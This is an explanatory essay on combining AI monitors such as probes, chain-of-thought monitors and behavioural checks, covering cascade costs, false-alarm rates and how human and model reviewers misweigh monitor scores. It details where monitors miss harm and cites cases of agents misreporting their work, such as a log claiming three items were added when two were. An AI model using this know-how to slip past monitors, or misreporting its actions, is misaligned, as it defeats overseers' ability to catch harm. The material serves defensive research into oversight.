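Dawes's method requires knowing the direction of each signal, so that a higher score always suggests more harm. It also works badly when two signals of unequal strength overlap heavily, as in the averaging example. A developer can check for that overlap without labels by correlating the monitors' scores on ordinary traffic. In the running example, with independent errors and 999 false alarms, equal weights would catch about 80 harmful tasks and the best weights would catch 83, a small loss in exchange for not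 having to estimate the weights.

### A cheap monitor in front of a costly one

The rules so far assume that both monitors read every task. In a sequence, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes on only the cases that look suspicious. The average cost per case is then:

cost = cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

If a probe costs 0.1% as much to run as a language model and sends the language model 5% of cases, the two together cost 5.1% as much as running the language model on every case.

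A task now has to get past the probe before the CoT monitor can flag it. At the original thresholds, the sequence therefore gives the same result as the "both" rule, with 28 catches and 30 false alarms, though the CoT monitor reads only about 3,000 tasks instead of 100,000. The developer can win back catches by having the probe pass on more tasks and setting the CoT monitor's threshold to use the whole budget of 999 false alarms. With the same bell curves:

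| Tasks the CoT monitor reads | Harmful tasks caught |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 69 |
| 50,000 | 75 |
| 100,000 (no first stage) | 70 |

In the top row, the probe passes on only 40 harmful tasks, so no second stage can catch the other 60. When the probe passes on 20,000 tasks, the sequence nearly matches the CoT monitor alone, though the CoT monitor reads only about a fifth as many tasks. When it passes on 50,000, the sequence does better than the CoT monitor alone, because the probe has removed half of the harmless tasks and the CoT monitor can have a lower threshold.

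*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in tests on requests for help with biological weapons. The researchers put cheap classifiers in front of a large language model. The best of these, including a simple probe, cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance, and some pairs did slightly better than the large model alone. The researchers think this happens because the two stages make different errors, so a lenient first stage removes many more false alarms than real catches. A strict first stage had the opposite effect and could make the pair worse than the probe alone. The costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the true ones confidential, and the test used a fixed set of requests from people who weren't trying to fool these probes.

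*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a larger version that Anthropic later built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on a smaller Claude model. The second stage combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so it still uses the evidence that triggered the second check. The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic without acting on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and the share of false alarms would have been lower because some of those refusals would have been correct.

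The system cost about one-fortieth as much as running a single language-model classifier on everything. That classifier refused slightly less traffic (0.038%). Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and two in 226,000 on the single classifier, too few to show that either is stronger. An earlier sequence used a small language model as its first stage and cost eight times as much as the version with the probe. That first stage passed on only about 10% of traffic and accounted for 77% of the total cost, so making the second stage cheaper would have saved little.

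Kramár and colleagues let the probe make more of the decisions itself. It clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the uncertain ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Past the optimum, sending more requests to Flash raised the error rate. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Letting the probe raise alarms by itself also prevents the second stage from dismissing cases that the probe correctly flagged, which can happen in a strict sequence.

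*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a behavioural check for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not its reasoning. A language model first quickly decides whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model looks again and reasons before making a final decision.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
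|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Planted data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The miss rate was estimated from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the check blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%.

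A sufficiently accurate probe might not need a second stage. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe that the company Reflection AI trained on more than a million labelled pieces of agent transcripts. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, and it slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6%. The researchers set both monitors to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless transcripts. That limit is far above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system refused, so an operator who wanted to block requests automatically would probably still need a stricter threshold or a second check.

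### False alarms over a long task

The earlier example, in which a 5% false-alarm rate per check became 40% over ten checks, is the "either" rule at work, since a single alarm is enough to flag the task. For n independent checks that each have a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for a harmless task is:

task false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Checks per task | 5% per check | 0.5% per check |
|---|---|---|
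| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

A developer who wants false alarms on no more than 5% of ten-step tasks needs a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, because whatever confuses a monitor at one step often confuses it at the next. Gao shows that if each of ten checks has a 5% false alarm rate, the rate for the whole task can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do.

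Even a small false-alarm rate per action adds up over a long session. At a rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 independent checks would have at least one false alarm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, include a blocked action, though some of those blocks will have been correct. Anthropic limits the disruption by telling the agent to find a safer route after a block. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

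Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to catch real harm. If it catches 20% of harmful steps and a harmful task contains five of them, it will catch the task about 67% of the time, again assuming the checks are independent. A theft that takes a single step gives the monitor only one chance to catch it, while all the harmless steps can still cause false alarms. To measure the net effect, a developer can take the highest score from each complete task and set the threshold using those scores, as Gao does.

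### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A threshold that produced 5% false alarms on a test set may produce more in use because the test set happened to contain easy cases. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the usual practice of picking the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within 5% on the sample. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 harmless cases, roughly half of the thresholds chosen this way had an actual false-alarm rate above 5%.

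A developer who wants more confidence has to set the threshold higher, and the most cautious choice is the highest score in the harmless sample. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed 5% only if every case in the sample came from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless cases. For n independent cases, the chance of that is .95ⁿ. It is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.9% with 59, so 59 is the smallest sample that can certify a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. In general, for a false-alarm budget α and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it:

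n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and they don't indicate how much harm the monitor will catch. With exactly 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score, so one unusual harmless transcript can push it above the scores of most harmful transcripts. With 93 cases, the developer can use the second-highest score, and larger samples allow a threshold closer to the true 5% point.

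The guarantee also requires cases that are independent, resemble those the monitor will see in use, and weren't used to train it. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. If the agent later works with different tools or on longer tasks, the guarantee no longer applies. This may be why Gao's thresholds for a 10% budget produced nearly twice as many false alarms on new cases.

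Two monitors that are each certified to meet a false-alarm limit can exceed it when combined. Suppose each has a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, and the pipeline raises an alarm when either monitor does. The pipeline will flag 9.75% of harmless tasks if the monitors' false alarms are independent, and up to 10% if they never coincide. A developer who adds a probe to an existing pipeline therefore has to choose the combination rule first, then set a new threshold using fresh harmless cases scored by the whole pipeline.

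## How extra signals change a reviewer's confidence and judgement

A combination rule gives each signal a fixed weight, but a reviewer may weigh the same signals differently from case to case. In experiments with experts and ordinary people, extra information often made them more confident in a judgement without making it more accurate, and sometimes made the judgement worse.

### More information, more confidence

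In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates a four-part case study of a 29-year-old man. After each part, they answered the same five-option questions about him and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Plous reports in *Overconfidence* that after the first part they got 26% of the answers right, when guessing would get 20%, but had estimated that 33% would be right. The other three parts raised their confidence but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident, and the psychologists' ratings didn't differ significantly from the students'.

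Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described research on eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict results from past performance. Each expert looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to have. He then predicted 40 past races four times, with more of his chosen variables each time. There were ten horses in each race, and Collins, in *Additional information*, gives the results for picking the winner:

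| Variables per horse | Winners picked correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

The average was flat, but individual experts differed. With more information, three of the eight got worse, two improved, and three stayed about the same, according to the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999). The experts also became less consistent with more information, changing their rankings more when they judged a race a second time, according to an excerpt from Slovic's talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020).

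Eight people is a small sample, and each of them had picked his best five variables first, so the later ones were less useful. A developer who adds a weak monitor to a stronger one is in much the same position. The result is weaker evidence about a signal that covers a kind of failure the reviewer couldn't otherwise see.

In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found in three studies that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one study, described by the psychologist Art Markman, college football experts predicted game results from information about the teams without knowing which schools were playing. The researchers suggest that people don't allow for limits on how much information they can use well.

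Extra information can also reduce accuracy. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw each team's win record and the halftime score, and half also saw the team names. Seeing the names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate, because the fans relied less on the statistics and tended to pick familiar teams even when the statistics favoured the opponent. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

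An ideal decision-maker could have ignored the names, as Good's theorem requires, but the fans didn't, and perhaps couldn't. A reviewer who sees a weak probe's score may also struggle to ignore it.

### Why agreement feels like confirmation

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argued that people are most confident in their predictions when the evidence is consistent. For example, people predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C. Kahneman and Tversky called this confidence the illusion of validity, because it often persists even when people know their predictions are poor.

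The trouble is that overlapping evidence is also more consistent. Suppose two monitors each correlate .50 with harm. If their scores follow bell curves, they compare as follows:

| Correlation between the monitors | Best combined correlation with harm | How often both scores fall on the same side of average |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | .67 | 53% |
| .80 | .53 | 80% |

The monitors in the second row agree far more often, so their reviewer will usually feel more certain, even though together they predict harm less well. In several studies, Kahneman and Tversky kept the accuracy of each piece of evidence the same and changed only how closely the pieces correlated. People were always more confident when the correlation was high.

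In the running example, an alarm from the CoT monitor is real about 6.5% of the time. If the probe also fires and the two monitors' errors are independent, that rises to 48%. But suppose mentions of passwords set off both monitors, so that the probe fires on half of the CoT monitor's false alarms and half of its real ones. The second alarm then adds no information and the figure stays at 6.5%, although the reviewer sees the same two alarms in both cases.

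The CIA chapter notes, however, that contradictory information sometimes lowers an analyst's confidence. Disagreement between signals can do the same to a reviewer, which may be healthy if the reviewer was overconfident.

### How irrelevant details weaken relevant ones

Irrelevant facts can also reduce the influence of relevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In a related experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people the reverse. When asked about a random member of the group with no further details, people gave a 30% or 70% chance that he was an engineer, in line with the proportions they had been given. The same people also read about Dick, a 30-year-old married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him. The description said nothing relevant to his profession, yet the median answer for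 him was 50% among both sets of participants.

A reviewer who knows only that the CoT monitor has raised an alarm can estimate that about 1 in 15 such alarms is real. A screen full of neutral details about the task could push that estimate towards even odds, or hide the one tool call that matters. Team names had a similar effect on how people used win records in Hall's experiments, even though names are not entirely irrelevant to a game.

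### Anchoring on an earlier score

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a number a person has already seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

Language models that act as reviewers can anchor on earlier scores too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers used the prompt to present each text as a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. They had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, without disclosing this to the models. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades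 than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

In a second test, on a company's human-labelled data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements towards the wrong answer. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the note reduced the overall effect on grades.

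The note contained more than a number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole shift. The effect was smallest on code review (0.05 points on average), the closest of the four tasks to checking an agent's work. A real monitor's score also deserves some weight, unlike a random one. But if a reviewing model shifts towards an earlier score, its own score is no longer independent. If the pipeline then adds the two scores, it counts part of the first monitor's evidence twice.

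### When the automatic verdict is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automatic signal even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists, who graded 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

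| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the bias but didn't remove it. We can't attribute the whole gap to the wrong advice, because the researchers didn't include a comparison with radiologists working unaided. Diagnostic Imaging notes this limitation, and that those radiologists might have found some of the 12 images harder anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so we can't apply the figures directly to a real product.

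AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancer cases that the tool missed, the median reader found 71% without AI but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at these images when the tool was on.

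The readers handled false alarms better. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the share they cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. In one healthy case where the marks scored only 10% or 35%, the number of readers who raised concern fell from six to two.

A weak monitor's missed detections may therefore be more dangerous than its false alarms. Suppose reviewers in the running example see the probe's result next to each of the CoT monitor's alarms. Of the 70 harmful tasks among those alarms, the probe flags 28 and passes 42. If reviewers recognised 71% of harmful tasks without the probe, they would catch about 50. If their detection fell to 39% whenever the probe showed a pass, they would catch only about 16 of the 42. Even if they caught all 28 that the probe flagged, the total would be 44,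 so the probe would make the review worse despite adding real information.

The radiology figures may not carry over to transcripts, and reviewers who know that the probe misses most harm might give its passes less weight. The size of the effect also varies between tasks and people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy scan, inexperienced readers called it unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers didn't change.

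### When people and AI do better together

These experiments concentrate on cases where the AI was wrong, but a developer deciding whether an aid is worth having needs to know its net effect over all cases. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

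On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Results varied greatly between experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54).

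One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This favours giving a weak monitor's score to an expert reviewer who can judge the transcript, and not to someone who can't and has to guess which signal to believe.

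Developers can't assume that the people checking AI agents are in the first position. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects, which looked fine but were wrong. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

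*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the browser showed only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, the 12 people in a test found errors faster (g = −0.65 for time) but were hardly more accurate (g = 0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

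*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts resemble informal monitors, and approval from a CoT monitor or a behavioural check could strengthen both habits. Neither of the experiments on agents showed people a separate monitor's score, so they can't show how large that effect would be.

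### Judging before seeing the score

If a score pulls a reviewer's judgement towards it, one possible remedy is to hide it until the reviewer has made an initial decision. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment of this kind, in which people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

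The experiment shows that people can still learn from advice after committing to an answer, but because everyone judged first, it can't show that judging first is better than seeing the AI's answer straight away. The feedback raised students' accuracy by 4.4 points across all images but lowered it by 3.4 points on images with disease. A developer who tests reviewers mostly on harmless transcripts could similarly see an overall gain while the reviewers catch less harm.

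Work on cognitive forcing offers more direct support. Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before accepting advice, for instance by giving their own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI, though people liked them less than easier interfaces. Reviewers with a thousand alarms to clear may find ways around an extra step they dislike.

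Hiding the score doesn't make the review fully blind, because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases can tell that some monitor fired. The developer can weaken that clue by mixing in some unflagged cases, though this means more reviews. The fix is simpler when the reviewer is a language model, because the developer can leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

### Showing the monitor's track record

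Most of the evidence gives little reason to expect that telling reviewers how often a monitor is wrong will improve their judgement. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' fields of study from short personality sketches. They told one group that such predictions were right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident (.56 against .70), but its predictions followed the sketches just as closely and were no nearer to the base rates. Similarly, officers who selected candidates for the Israeli army knew from research that their assessments only moderately predicted performance, yet they still made predictions as extreme as the actual results.

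Warnings may fail in other ways. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which exposing a model's weaknesses made people rely on it less overall but didn't help them tell its good answers from its bad ones. The RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports Dratsch's suggestion to show radiologists the AI's confidence and teach them how it reasons. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence displays nor explanations made a significant difference on average.

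Letting reviewers discover the track record for themselves looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. Only ten included experiments that told participants the right answer after each case. They compared each pair with the better of the person and the AI:

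| What participants received | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations may persuade people to trust an AI, while feedback lets them check whether that trust is justified. The evidence is tentative because none of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, and the interval for the first row includes zero. Plous describes a similar pattern outside AI, where weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who regularly learn how their predictions turned out, show little or no overconfidence.

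Reviewers of AI agents seldom get feedback on their decisions, because real harm is rare and they may never find out what they missed. Developers can provide it by planting harmful tasks in the queue and revealing the answer after each decision. The planted tasks need to include some that the monitor fails to flag, or reviewers will learn only how to handle its alarms.

### One score or several

A developer can also combine the monitors' scores by formula and show the reviewer only the result. This prevents the reviewer from counting overlapping signals twice, because the formula can allow for the overlap, but the combined score can still act as an anchor. Slovic's results suggest that reviewers may lose little accuracy if they see fewer numbers. However, none of these experiments compared reviewers who saw one combined score with reviewers who saw the separate scores, so the benefit is plausible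 but untested.

It also hides which monitor fired, information that can help the reviewer decide where to look. If only the behavioural check raised an alarm, rereading the agent's reasoning may waste time. A display could highlight the suspicious tool call without scoring it separately, though the reviewer might then look less closely at everything else.

There is stronger evidence for combining the reviewer's own judgement with the monitors' scores by formula. Berger and colleagues write that human-AI pairs reliably beat both the person and the AI alone when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. With this method, the reviewer would rate the transcript without seeing any scores, and the pipeline would add that rating to the weighted sum as another signal. Developers could then measure the reviewer's miss rate and overlap with each monitor on planted cases, as they would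 for a new probe.

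## What happens when people overrule a validated score

Probation officers and judges often work with scores that estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime, and they can usually set the score aside. An override is a person's decision to replace the result of a scoring rule with their own judgement. The final prediction then depends on a second signal that is usually weaker than the first. Researchers have used later arrest records, which show who offended, to check on a large scale whether overrides make predictions better or worse.

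### The broken leg

The best-known argument for allowing overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows the man has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for such a rare event, so the observer should overrule it. According to CogSci Summaries, Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted in a 1989 article that someone who detects such a rare fact can beat the formula.

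The argument only covers very strong facts. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override pays only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person uses it. That requires:

P(fact | formula wrong) / P(fact | formula right) > P(formula right) / P(formula wrong)

Suppose the formula gives each of 1,000 people an 85% chance of going to the cinema, and 850 go. For overruling the formula to improve accuracy, the fact that prompts it must occur at a rate at least 5.7 times as high among the 150 who stay at home as among the 850 who go. A broken leg easily meets this standard. But if the observer overrules the formula for anyone who looks tired, and 60 of those who stay at home and 200 of those who go look tired, the observer corrects 60 wrong predictions and makes 200 correct ones wrong.

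Looking tired was evidence that a person would stay at home, since 23% of tired-looking people did, compared with 15% of the whole group. It should have lowered the predicted chance of going from 85% to 77%, which is still a prediction that the person will go. The observer did harm by replacing a strong signal with a weak one instead of using the weak one to adjust the prediction.

### Formulas against experts

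Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas since the 1950s. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of predictions about health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By one count, formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 of 136 studies and experts in 8, with little difference in the other 65. The formulas' advantage was larger when the experts had interviewed the person.

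The evidence on crime may be weaker than people assume. Viljoen and colleagues conducted an umbrella review (a review of reviews) because people widely believe that risk tools beat unaided judgement, but the quality of the evidence was unclear.

Overriding a score should also be easier than competing with a formula. An expert who sees the score first can accept it in ordinary cases and override it only in broken-leg cases, where a rare fact the score leaves out changes the likely outcome. Even a mediocre expert could therefore, in principle, improve on the score.

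### Overrides in US federal supervision

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers. Officers rate each person on 15 risk factors, such as criminal history and drug problems. The total, from 0 to 18, places the person in one of four levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. An officer who disagrees can change the level with a supervisor's approval. The researchers then checked who was arrested again within two years.

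Officers changed the level for 27,480 people (10.6%), and about 99% of the changes were upward. Nearly half of the low-risk people whose level they changed went straight to the highest level. The arrest rates of those 27,480 people show what happened to the predictions:

| Level | New arrests, by original level | New arrests, by changed level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
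| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (only 33 people) | 16.9% |

The original levels separated people with a 7% arrest rate from people with a 28% rate. After the overrides, the moderate and high levels had the same arrest rate, and the rate at the high level was below the average for everyone supervised (18.9%).

The size of the loss depended on the kind of override. Federal policy let officers raise anyone convicted of a sex offence, whatever their score, and had similar provisions for a few other groups, such as people with severe mental illness. For anyone else, the officer had to write a justification. The AUROCs cover only the people whose level changed:

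| Reason for the override | People | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | .66 | .51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | .63 | .60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | .67 | .63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | .67 | .56 |

Officers moved 93% of the sex-offence group to the highest level. A label that is the same for everyone has an AUROC of .5, so the blanket override discarded nearly all the score's information about how these people differed. Only 13.6% of the group had a new arrest, so the override couldn't be justified on the grounds that the whole group was unusually dangerous.

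Discretionary overrides did much less damage. Officers usually moved people up by one level, and moving everyone up one level would leave their order almost unchanged. The AUROC fell because officers moved some people further than others, and these choices didn't match who was later arrested. Nine in ten people kept their original level, so overrides also affected the whole system's accuracy less than the table suggests.

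### Counting the same fact twice

The officers' written reasons help explain why discretion didn't improve the predictions. The most common was a drug or alcohol problem, which they gave in 25% of the discretionary overrides that Cohen and colleagues could classify. Others were failure to comply with supervision (12%) and criminal history (10%). The score already includes all three, and more than half of all the reasons cited factors that the officer had just entered into it.

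An officer who raises a score because of drug problems is adding weight by feel to a factor that the formula already weights using data on who reoffended. The officer might reasonably think that the formula gives drug problems too little weight, but the adjustment counts the same evidence twice, as running an identical monitor twice would. A broken leg, by contrast, is a fact that the formula doesn't include.

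Some reasons had little to do with risk. For example, 9% of these overrides cited electronic monitoring of the person's location, which adds to the officer's work but doesn't by itself make the person more dangerous.

### The same pattern with other scores

The federal results fit those from other systems. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools. In the studies that separately analysed people whose scores were overridden, the pooled AUROC for this group fell from .674 before the override (95% interval .638 to .711) to .593 after it (.540 to .646).

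*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) studied 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those changes raised it. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that overrides reduced accuracy most for people convicted of sex offences. Assessors had partly relied on characteristics unrelated to risk.

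A smaller Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018) suggests that excessive caution doesn't explain all of this, even though most overrides raise the risk level. Cohen and colleagues report that assessors in that study changed the level for 237 of 3,646 people, lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93. The AUROC among those people still fell.

Overrides don't always make predictions measurably worse. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) cites a study in which overrides improved prediction, though it included only 19 of them. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where assessors changed 7% of the risk levels, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. Rare overrides may do little harm to a system as a whole, but they are worth having only if they improve predictions in the cases they change.

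### When officers override

Frechette and Lussier looked for the circumstances that lead to an override. They examined 15,744 people serving sentences in Quebec, each with a score from 0 to 43. Assessors changed the risk level for only 4.1% of them, but the rate rose steeply for certain combinations:

| Group | Share with an override |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.1% |
| Score of 10 or less | 12.6% |
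| Score of 10 or less, violent or sexual offence | 29.8% |
| The same, and seen as intimidating or controlling | 54.1% |
| Score of 23 or more | 1.2% |

All the overrides in the 54.1% group raised the person's level. Assessors were therefore most likely to override when the score was low and the offence was frightening. Frechette and Lussier connect this to dread, the tendency to give too much weight to rare but terrible events.

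Officers may also raise supervision levels to avoid blame, since they may have to answer for a later crime by someone they left at a low level but will rarely be criticized for supervising a harmless person too closely. Evidence from bail hearings fits this explanation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the decision turns out badly.

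Public pressure doesn't seem to make people better at using a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendant misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

### Seriousness and prevention

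These studies may measure officers against a standard the officers weren't trying to meet. The scores predict any new arrest, whereas an officer may care much more about a rape than a shoplifting charge. Frechette and Lussier argue that assessors use overrides more to manage risk than to correct predictions, by arranging closer supervision for people who could do grave harm.

That is a legitimate aim, but raising the risk level is a poor way to pursue it, because the changed level no longer distinguishes a person who is likely to offend from one who is unlikely to offend but would do great damage. An agency could instead record likelihood and severity separately and base supervision on both. If the objection were right, overrides should also at least help to predict serious offences. But Cohen and colleagues cite a 2016 study of Canadian youths by Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir in which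 overrides made predictions worse for violent and sexual reoffending as well as for non-violent reoffending.

A harder objection is that closer supervision may prevent the offence the officer predicted. Suppose an officer correctly judges that a man with a low score is dangerous, raises his supervision level, and keeps him out of trouble through weekly visits. In the data, the override looks like a mistake. Downward overrides have the same problem, because looser supervision might allow an offence that makes the score look right.

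Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the changed levels, so the overrides only moved people between levels. This reply fails because both figures come from the same arrests of the same people, grouped in two ways. They would match even if supervision had prevented thousands of crimes.

Prevention can't explain the blanket override's AUROC of .51, because a label shared by 93% of a group can't rank its members, whatever supervision achieves. For discretionary overrides, an equal reduction in everyone's risk would leave the ranking roughly unchanged. Prevention could hide the officers' skill only if it worked best on the people they had moved furthest. This is possible, since those people also got the largest increase in supervision. But an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments found that overridden people reoffended at about the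 same rate as others at their original level. Either they had never been riskier, or the extra supervision happened to cancel their extra risk almost exactly.

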